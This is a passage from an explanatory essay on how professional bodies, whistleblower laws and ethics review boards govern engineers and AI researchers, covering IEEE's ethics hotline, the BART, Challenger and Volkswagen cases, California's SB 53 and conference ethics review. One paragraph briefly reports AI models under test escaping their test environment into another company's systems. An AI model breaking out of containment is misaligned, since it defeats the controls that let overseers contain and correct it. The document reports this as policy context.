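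A revocation covers only one state. Gillum's other registrations ended slowly, according to records at the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing. Alabama revoked his in June 1986, relying on Missouri's file. Colorado suspended his in November 1986, and he surrendered it in July 1987. He still held a valid Wisconsin registration in early 1988, more than two years after the Missouri order, and then gave it up by agreement. If he had contested the Wisconsin case, the state would have had to prove it by "clear, satisfactory and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than in most civil lawsuits.

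Courts sometimes side with the engineer. In *Bruce F. Bird v. Missouri Board of Architects*, an engineer reviewed plans that an architect had submitted, changed them to satisfy the city, and sealed them. The commission authorised discipline, but the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously reversed the decision, reasoning that by sealing the plans he had taken full responsibility for them, as the law required. The narrower NSPE definition of responsible charge might have counted against him, but NSPE's opinions do not settle what state law requires.

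ASCE judged the Hyatt engineer of record separately, in what Hoke (2011) calls perhaps the first true test of the society's new duty to hold public safety paramount. Its conduct committee rejected his argument that each person in the design process answered only for their own part, and recommended expulsion. The board of directors instead suspended him for three years, finding him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, both of which the state had found. ASCE could not discipline the project engineer, who was not a member.

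### What a voluntary society can do to a member

If Missouri had not acted, the engineer of record could have kept sealing drawings while his ASCE membership was suspended, because ASCE had no power over his license.

ACM sends publishing disputes to its Publications Board, and complaints under its code of ethics or anti-harassment policy to its ethics committee. Under ACM's procedures as of 2022, the committee's chair reviews a written recommendation, consults ACM's chief executive and decides whether the person broke the code. The penalty can be a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, a ban from conferences or from publishing with ACM, suspension or expulsion. According to ACM, anyone sanctioned has thirty days to appeal and must present new material or other substantive information that might change the decision.

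The harm done by an ACM penalty depends on the person's job. A university computer scientist barred from publishing with ACM may lose a large part of a career, because ACM runs many of the field's main conferences. The pump engineer's manager could be expelled from ACM and still have the authority to demand another signature.

IEEE accepts reports by telephone or through a website. Anyone with personal knowledge of the facts can report a member, a staff member or an outsider who takes part in IEEE activities, according to IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021). The person making the report gets a key and password, and IEEE asks them to check back after seven to ten business days for questions or feedback. IEEE's heaviest penalty is also expulsion.

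| | State licensing boards | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face a complaint | Licence holders and licensed firms | Members, authors and people at ACM events | Members, staff and people in IEEE activities |
| Heaviest penalty | Revoked licence | Expulsion | Expulsion |
| Work afterwards | No licensed practice in that state | Unchanged in law | Unchanged in law |
| Size | 1,021,124 licences nationally | Roughly 100,000 members | More than 400,000 members |
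| Published figures on discipline | Often individual orders; yearly totals are hard to find | No yearly count | No yearly count |

ACM and IEEE do not appear to publish how many complaints they receive under their codes each year, how many they investigate or how many end in a sanction. ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) set out a draft policy on what the association should reveal after finding a violation, and acknowledged that some people think ACM should disclose more because of its central place in computing. Secret sanctions may deter the people who receive them, but other members learn nothing from them about what the code forbids in practice, and the public cannot tell how strictly an association enforces its code.

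Secrecy and caution do have a purpose. ASCE once expelled members over a report alleging fraud in the San Gabriel Dam scandal while legal action was still under way. Hoke thinks today's conduct committee would be unlikely to find that they had "falsely or maliciously" harmed another engineer. ASCE now puts ethics complaints on hold until all related litigation ends. That should prevent a repeat, but it could also delay the society's verdict by years after a disaster like the Hyatt.

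### IEEE's ethics hotline

IEEE set up a Member Conduct Committee in 1978 to discipline members who behaved improperly and to recommend support for members whose employers had punished them for following IEEE's code. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who had helped write the code, described the committee as almost dormant for the next 18 years. It used its disciplinary power once in that period, although IEEE had more than 200,000 members for most of that time.

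IEEE's new Ethics Committee, which Unger later chaired, opened a telephone and email hotline in August 1996. IEEE staff answered routine questions and passed the rest to committee volunteers, who generally replied within a few days. The volunteers talked the problem through with the caller and suggested what to do next, but they did not give legal advice or claim to speak for IEEE. One or two people a week contacted the hotline.

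Some of the problems were serious. An engineer testing computer chip wafers said his managers had told him to falsify the results in order to cheat the supplier. Another had found a misplaced valve in an infant respirator that could expose babies to dangerously high pressure. One caller was in nearly the same position as the infusion pump engineer, because a hospital's software team had fallen so far behind on an intensive care monitoring system that it planned to cut back on testing.

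The volunteers told some callers that they had probably been badly treated but would struggle to prove it, and should look for another job. They referred two other callers to the Member Conduct Committee, which recommended support for both. IEEE's Executive Committee agreed to give such support for the first time since 1978.

IEEE's Executive Committee closed the hotline in August 1997. IEEE's lawyers thought it exposed the institute to lawsuits, and the Insurance Committee had recommended closing it as too risky. According to Unger, nobody asked the Ethics Committee for its side. IEEE then appointed a task force, which praised the Ethics Committee's work and recommended reopening the hotline at once. The task force had obtained quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance. In February 1998 the treasurer told the Executive Committee that the available policies were unsatisfactory,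 and another officer suggested that the bylaws might not allow a hotline. The Executive Committee rejected the recommendation and refused to release the task force's report.

Unger answered the legal argument by citing two other associations. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, took more than 7,000 calls a year on its ethics line, and no one had sued over them. The American Association of University Professors had advised professors on disputes with their employers for decades, also without a lawsuit.

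If the accountants' 7,000 calls produced no lawsuit, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3 in 7,000. At that rate, a hotline with about 75 calls a year could expect at most one lawsuit in 30 years. Calls about an employer's safety failures may be riskier than accountants' questions, so the real rate could be higher, but the hotline would probably still have been insurable.

Unger argued that IEEE ran larger risks elsewhere and cited the Hydrolevel case, in which ASME had to pay $4.74 million, but that case supports the lawyers more than he acknowledged. Volunteers on an ASME committee had used an answer to an inquiry about its boiler code to damage a competitor's business, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. IEEE's hotline also had volunteers answering inquiries. They had no rival to harm and did not claim to speak for the institute, so the danger was smaller, but a lawyer who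 knew the case had reason to worry.

Unger ran the hotline, so he was not a neutral witness. At least one reader disputed his account in a letter to the same magazine, published as *Unger has incorrect perception of IEEE* (Argintar, 1999). The task force's report was not published, so the institute's reasoning is known mostly through Unger, who thought the institute was wrong.

IEEE ended the Ethics Committee itself in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, and later merged its remaining functions with the Member Conduct Committee. ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a first-hand account by a campaigner for the old services, reports that the merged committee's manual keeps it out of conflicts between employees and employers. Most of the hotline's serious callers had such conflicts. IEEE's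 current reporting line accepts complaints about members but does not offer the pump engineer someone to talk to about her manager.

### Good conduct or weak detection?

A society that sanctions almost nobody might have very well-behaved members, or it might rarely find out what they do. The number of sanctions alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, a society of 100,000 members that punishes five of them a year would be catching half of all serious breaches if there were ten a year, but only one in 200 if there were a thousand.

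The hotline provides some evidence that misconduct is not rare. If it were, giving engineers an easier way to report problems should have turned up very little. Instead, the Executive Committee backed two engineers in about a year, after backing one in the previous 18 years. Unger thought very few members knew the service existed. The accountants' body, which is of similar size, received roughly 90 times as many calls, which also suggests that engineers' problems are underreported, although many of the accountants' calls were probably routine questions about their detailed rules.

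The hotline, though, is more direct evidence about engineers in trouble than about engineers who deserve punishment. The people at fault were often managers, and may not have belonged to IEEE. Unger acknowledged in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, a collection drawn mostly from the hotline, that nobody had carefully investigated most of the cases. So the hotline shows that serious complaints existed and were not reaching IEEE, but not how many IEEE members broke the code.

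The kinds of offence that state boards punish may indicate how well they detect misconduct. Ellis (2025), in *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, reviewed ten years of discipline in New York and noted that some engineers were disciplined for administrative matters such as missing continuing education. A board can find these lapses in its own files, whereas a bad calculation can go unnoticed until something breaks. If most sanctions are for offences that are easy to see, weak detection becomes the likelier explanation for the scarcity of other sanctions. However, Ellis's article appears on the website of a company that sells continuing education and so has a reason to emphasise missed courses. Someone would need to count the cases properly to establish what share of sanctions are for such offences.

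Two kinds of data would distinguish between the explanations much better. The first is a random audit, in which a state board would pick 500 sealed designs and pay independent engineers to recheck them. If they found no serious faults, the true rate would probably be below 0.6 per cent, and a low sanction rate would seem justified. If they found five designs with serious faults, the true rate would probably be between about 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. In a state whose engineers seal 20,000 designs a year, even the lower figure would mean about 60 designs with serious faults each year, compared with the board's handful of sanctions.

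The other method compares two lists. Suppose that over ten years courts in one state found 60 engineers grossly negligent, the licensing board sanctioned 15 engineers for gross negligence, and three names appear on both lists. The board caught 3 of the courts' 60, or 5 per cent. If it catches 5 per cent of all grossly negligent engineers, its 15 sanctions imply a total of about 300. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but a lawsuit often prompts a complaint to the board, which adds shared names and makes the board look better at detection than it is. The true total would then be above 300.

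An ethics body may decline to punish a breach it knows about. ASCE's directors softened their own committee's recommendation in a case involving 114 deaths. A count of sanctions alone would miss such decisions, so a useful report would give the number of complaints received, cases investigated and penalties imposed each year. The International City/County Management Association, whose members run local governments, already reports the results of its ethics reviews by fiscal year, according to its complaints page. ACM and IEEE could publish the same totals without naming anyone.

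## Protection for engineers who refuse or report

IEEE's hotline volunteers were realistic when they advised some callers to look for another job. Engineering codes tell engineers to warn someone when the public is in danger, but American employers have traditionally been free to dismiss people for almost any reason, and no engineering society can give a member their job back.

### BART

In 1967 Westinghouse won the contract for automatic train control on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a public railway around San Francisco. Holger Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, spent ten months with the Westinghouse team and came to doubt that the system would work. In one memo he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. His colleague Max Blankenzee, a programmer, also wrote memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in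 another department, complained about poor supervision of installation and testing, also without success.

In late 1971 the three men took their concerns to Daniel Helix, one of BART's twelve directors. According to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Helix told the press, the board backed its managers by a large majority, and the managers worked out who had talked to him. On 3 March 1972 BART fired all three men without written reasons.

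As NSPE's code then asked, they had treated the public welfare as paramount and notified "the proper authority" of dangerous conditions. Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), which investigated and concluded that the three had acted in the public interest. BART's managers refused to meet the society, so it sent a report to the State Senate, and the legislature opened an inquiry. On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART opened, a faulty transistor corrupted a speed command. A train accelerated when it should have slowed, overran Fremont station and injured several passengers. Expert studies then confirmed the engineers' criticisms. BART spent millions more on the system, and Unger later judged its service very good. The warning therefore probably made the railway safer, but only after the Fremont accident.

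Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* reports that in November 1972 some CSPE officers, including the president who had started the investigation, charged the local chapter with unethical behaviour, citing a clause against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but CSPE soon withdrew its support, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building the railway.

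The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. In January 1975 IEEE, which was not a party to the case, filed an amicus curiae brief. It took no side on the facts but argued that an engineer's contract includes an unstated promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. If the court had agreed, engineers could have enforced the main duty in their codes against their employers.

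Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, and the engineers accepted a reported $75,000, about a twelfth of their claim. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. A protected way to raise the matter anonymously would have given them less reason to lie. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on IEEE's argument in this case, though lawyers used it in later ones. All three men took one to two years to rebuild their careers.

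The case also led IEEE to create its 1978 procedure for supporting members. ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a campaigner's submission, counts three major cases before 2005 in which IEEE gave support. In each, the employer had already fired the engineer.

### Challenger

Six months before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on Morton Thiokol's full-time task force on the booster seals, warned in a memo that failing to fix them could result in "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026). The night before the launch, he and four colleagues argued against launching for hours (Los Angeles Times, *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch*, 2012) before Lund gave way to his boss.

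NSPE's clause on overruled engineers would not have helped much before the Challenger launch. It directs them to their employer, who already knew, or the client, NASA, which had already heard their evidence. It also mentions other appropriate authorities, but with the launch hours away it is hard to say who that would have been. One more internal report was also unlikely to overcome what the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a known fault when nothing terrible has happened yet.

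Boisjoly then told the presidential commission investigating the disaster about the warnings. Pennisi's *Challenger's Whistle-Blower* describes how colleagues shunned him. He took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder and soon resigned, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*. He set up a forensic engineering business and gave more than 300 lectures on ethics and organisations. He also brought two lawsuits, for $3 billion, claiming that Thiokol had damaged his professional reputation. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1988 that a federal judge had dismissed both and barred him from filing them again.

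Boisjoly's support from professional and scientific bodies came mainly as prizes, including one from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1988. As a structural engineer, he was outside the fields that IEEE's procedure served. A law against retaliatory dismissal might not have helped him either, because he resigned. Courts can order an employer to pay a dismissed engineer, but they can do little if colleagues stop speaking to the engineer.

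### Volkswagen

The cold-weather shuttle launch broke no law, but Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which its engineers knew about, was plainly illegal. From about 2006, a group of them realised they could not design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits, and they developed software to cheat the official test. BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* draws on a statement of facts that the company later admitted was true. Some engineers objected in late 2006, but a manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. Engineers objected again the next year, and the company again carried on. Later, supervisors worked with engineers to refine the software and encouraged them to hide it better.

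The ACM/IEEE-CS code would have required a software engineer to refuse, and then to go to the authorities once the manager's answer made further discussion pointless. Those who objected kept the matter inside the company, and apparently no professional body stepped in. The EU directive that now protects people who report many kinds of breaches of EU law did not yet exist, so anyone who reported it outside the company would have taken a large risk.

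American criminal law eventually raised the risks for engineers who took part in Volkswagen's emissions cheating. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the case covered about 590,000 cars, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. Liang, an engineer who had helped design the software, also pleaded guilty. Prosecution is a harsher penalty than a colleague's disapproval, and it also reaches outside contractors who have never heard of an engineering code. But it deters people only if they expect to be caught, and the cheating went on for years.

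These three cases are famous because the warnings failed. When a manager listens and fixes the fault, there is usually no lawsuit or news story, so the cases are a poor guide to how often engineers speak up or how often doing so works.

### New protections for AI workers

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated.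 The engineers at Thiokol had also warned of a danger rather than a crime, whereas the emissions cheating at Volkswagen was illegal.

The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous route exists, staff should try it before going public.

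California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned part of this into law for companies that train the largest models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law, including SB 53, to the government. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report catastrophic dangers that break no law. A danger qualifies only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways the law lists, such as a model escaping control.

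Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The law also does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press.

In 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of event, but to be protected, an employee who had foreseen this and told California's attorney general would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the 50-person or $1 billion threshold.

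She might have done better to report a breach of the company's safety policy. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, so any employee can report a failure to comply as a breach of the law. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's policies. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that threshold until it can build better controls, but it has not confirmed that it reached it. If that pledge is part of the framework SB 53 requires, an employee who reasonably believed OpenAI had broken it could report the breach without estimating how many people might die.

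The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and report disclosures to the board every quarter. The BART engineers had to find a sympathetic director themselves. If a company retaliates, the state can fine it up to $10,000, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The employee's lawsuit is the larger threat, because it can bring damages and attorney's fees, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

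| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act channel | Senator Grassley's federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Breaches of law; for some staff, catastrophic danger | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law; "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered in a version attached to the defence bill |
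| Status | In force | Open since November 2025; protection against retaliation since 2 August 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 |

The EU's whistleblower channel sends reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI rules. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that people can report anonymously and still exchange messages with officials, who aim to give feedback within three months. But the channel is for breaches of the AI Act, so it is less useful to someone worried about a lawful risk.

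In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, think Grassley's bill is the best of these. Its "substantial and specific" test already applies to federal employees and sets no minimum number of deaths. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September senators from both parties were negotiating another AI safety bill, largely prompted by an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

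Retaliation remains difficult to prove. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns about its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). In October three dismissed OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. In such cases both accounts could be partly true, since a warning to outsiders often includes something the company considers confidential.

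### Speaking together

Some AI workers have tried to reduce the personal risk by speaking as a group. On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures on the first day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

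Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. No professional body was behind it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signatories had different reasons for signing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

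Leaders' support made signing much safer than writing a memo about O-rings, but many people still hid their names. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. In the 2024 letter, which criticised employers directly, all four current OpenAI employees were anonymous. These figures suggest that even an approved message feels risky to some staff, though they do not measure how often staff raise concerns, and people have many reasons to avoid publicity.

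The signatories said each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, a problem much like the one Davis saw among engineers. But they did not promise to refuse any particular work, so no signatory can tell a manager that the other 1,133 would refuse too. An earlier letter came closer to such a promise. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of employees had urged their leaders to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. But those employees did not promise to refuse the work themselves.

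### What a code adds to the law

The BART case is good evidence that the law can protect engineers in ways a code of ethics cannot. The engineers followed the code and lost their jobs, their professional society gave up, and they got money only by suing. IEEE's best contribution was trying to turn an ethical duty into a legal one.

The case for codes rests on Luegenbiehl and Davis's point that an engineer needs a shared standard to object as an engineer. A statute against retaliation does not specify how many tests are enough. Courts can also use a code to decide whether a dismissal was wrongful, but only if the code is specific. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court decided the case of Grace Pierce, a doctor who had opposed testing a drug containing saccharin on patients. The court accepted that employers may not dismiss people for obeying a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional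 code can sometimes express such a mandate. Unger saw the case as taking IEEE's principle further, but Pierce lost because the Hippocratic oath she relied on was too general to forbid the tests.

The law therefore does more to keep an objector employed, while a precise code can help decide whether the objection was justified. SB 53 combines the two by letting staff hold a company to its published safety framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes a justification for any material change. A professional body could set limits that no single employer can rewrite, but those limits would have to be much more exact than ACM's call for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, which is about as general as the Hippocratic oath.

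## Ethics review of research before it begins

The engineers at BART and Morton Thiokol objected after their employers had settled on a design or a date, and they risked their careers by doing so. Ethics review makes it a committee's job to raise objections before the work begins. Researchers describe their project to the committee, which weighs the risks and then approves the plan, asks for changes or, rarely, refuses. It may review the project again if the plan changes.

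### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs), which are committees at universities and hospitals, review research on people before it begins. They take their principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, turned these principles into requirements.

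A psychologist who wants to test a sleep app on students has to send an institutional review board (IRB) her procedure, her consent form and everything the students will see. The board checks that the study exposes nobody to unnecessary risk, that the remaining risk is reasonable given the likely benefits, that she chooses participants fairly and that they can give informed consent. She can't collect data until the board approves the study, and she has to submit any changes to the design.

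Most AI research never reaches an ethics board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that institutional review boards such as Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as outside their remit because its subject is not human behaviour. The Common Rule also exempts much research on existing data, including publicly available data. Under the same rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

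An IRB could give any of three reasons for declining to review a project that trains a face-recognition program on photographs from the public web. The team is studying a program rather than people, its data is public, and the worst harm, such as a government using the program to find dissidents, would come after the study ends.

One reason for the clause on long-range effects is that, without it, a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the policies that might follow. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* argues that the clause is still too restrictive, because research on people often affects whole communities.

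### The Menlo Report and the security conferences

Security researchers ran into this gap early, around 2009, when they were arguing about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control. A researcher who infiltrates a botnet can learn how it works, but she is handling machines whose owners never agreed to take part. The debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which applies the Belmont principles to computing research. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) explains that the Menlo Report covers more than the people who consent to take part, because security research can affect live systems and everyone who uses them.

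The Menlo Report gives principles and a few examples, but *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) notes that it recommends no concrete practices for particular activities. The report also spread slowly. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and found that none cited the report until 2022, ten years after it came out.

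University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code changes to the people who maintain the Linux operating system, without their consent. The university's IRB decided that this was not research on humans, although the experiment tested whether human reviewers would notice the flaws. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2021, and the maintainers were furious. The next year the symposium and another conference, USENIX Security, set up research ethics committees.

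These committees review a paper when an ordinary reviewer flags it. One or two members read it, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs decide. Three of the four conferences had such a committee in early 2026. The fourth, ACM CCS, left ethics concerns to the chairs of its subject tracks.

USENIX Security went further in 2025 and required an ethics section in every paper. It rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mostly because the section was missing. The conference enforced its rule, but a missing section is weak evidence of how researchers treated people. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom feared that more rules would produce mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section.

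### Flags at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began ethics review in 2020. It also told authors to include a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, good and bad, and replaced the statement with a checklist the next year.

| Year | Submissions | Papers in ethics review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
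| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers judged severe |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged (3.8%) | No figure in the chairs' report |

The first two rows are not comparable because only papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers in 2020, while every flagged paper did in 2021, according to the chairs' account in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The chairs wanted the 2021 process to be "educational, not prohibitive". The 2022 count comes from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) had put it at 500 and found no apparent ethical problem in about 150 of those papers.

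Reviewers disagree a great deal about what to flag. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't random. But a paper that one committee flagged had only about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other.

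The ethics reviewers, who were chosen for their expertise, did better but still often disagreed. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both saw no problem in about 35 per cent of cases, and they disagreed in another 26 per cent.

The 2026 NeurIPS rules still treat ethics review mainly as advice. NeurIPS (2026) describes it as a second round of review that is neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, and the programme committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases, for gross violations of the conference's code. Reviewers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, apply the ACM code (FAccT, 2026).

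The best evidence on whether flags change research comes from ICLR, another large AI conference, which makes rejected papers and their reviews public. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then compared 446 flagged papers that ICLR did not accept with the versions their authors later released.

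In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17 per cent), for instance by removing names from data or adding a safety evaluation.

Some of the flags were probably mistaken, and authors could reasonably ignore those. If 35 per cent were mistaken, as the NeurIPS figures might suggest, and authors ignored all of them, about 290 papers had a real problem and 26 per cent of those changed, which is still low. The true effect could be smaller, because some authors would have made the same changes anyway, or larger, because the study could not count projects that authors abandoned after a flag.

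Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. Reviewers at the next conference may never learn of the problem, and given the 13 per cent overlap at NeurIPS, they may well not notice it independently. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit. They also recommend a first ethics check before the main experiments, because authors have already collected the data and built the system by the time they submit a paper.

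### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 by reviewing proposals for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The institute releases no funds until the review is complete.

| | IRB | Conference ethics review | Stanford's ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before data collection | After the paper is written | Before the grant is paid |
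| Main question | Could this harm participants? | Does the paper breach the conference's ethics rules? | Could this harm society or groups within it? |
| What it can hold up | The study | Publication at that conference | The grant |

Applicants write a statement of a page or more that first describes the risks to society, particular groups and the rest of the world. In the second part, they explain what principles should limit those risks and how the design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues, who created and ran the process, added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

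The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. Two academics from different fields then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, 16 in all (39 per cent), and eventually supported every project. One large grant was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and the researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, using technology that an oppressive employer could abuse. After two rounds the researchers promised to explain their privacy protections in every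 paper they published. The tutoring commitment limits what the team can build, while the privacy promise is closer to the changes of wording that Nishi and colleagues found at ICLR.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants and heard from 23 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a concrete change, and one of those had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six thought it was too early to say but expected some influence. Five saw no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

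The study had no control group and no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some applicants had chosen this grant because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. The results show that researchers found the process bearable and often useful, but not how the same projects would have turned out without it.

One engineer who went through several rounds of review complained that it had begun to feel like "busy work" because the panel's questions were never going to alter the design. But counting the changes a panel requests misses what researchers do in anticipation of review. Another engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology to avoid being embarrassed in front of the panel. In a later case, a team building a tool to predict the toxicity of chemicals realized from the template's examples that someone could use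 it to find poisons, and proposed safeguards before any panellist had read the proposal. Two anecdotes can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that filling in a tedious form can still make researchers think about misuse.

By November 2024, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. These figures show what applicants and panellists worried about, but the letter has no new data on whether project designs changed.

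Bernstein and colleagues hoped that other universities would copy the process, but the 2024 letter names none that had. Luccioni and colleagues mention that Microsoft and DeepMind conduct similar reviews of their own work. The letter was a reply to the US National Science Foundation, which Congress had directed to consider ethical and social risks when judging grant proposals, as UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains. Stanford's team suggested that applicants, who already have to describe how their work might benefit society, should also describe the harm it might do.

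A grant condition applies only to people who want the grant. Bernstein and colleagues use this point to respond to concerns about academic freedom, since a researcher who dislikes the review can look for money elsewhere. But a researcher whose project the panel would have stopped can do the same.

### Whether review reduces harm

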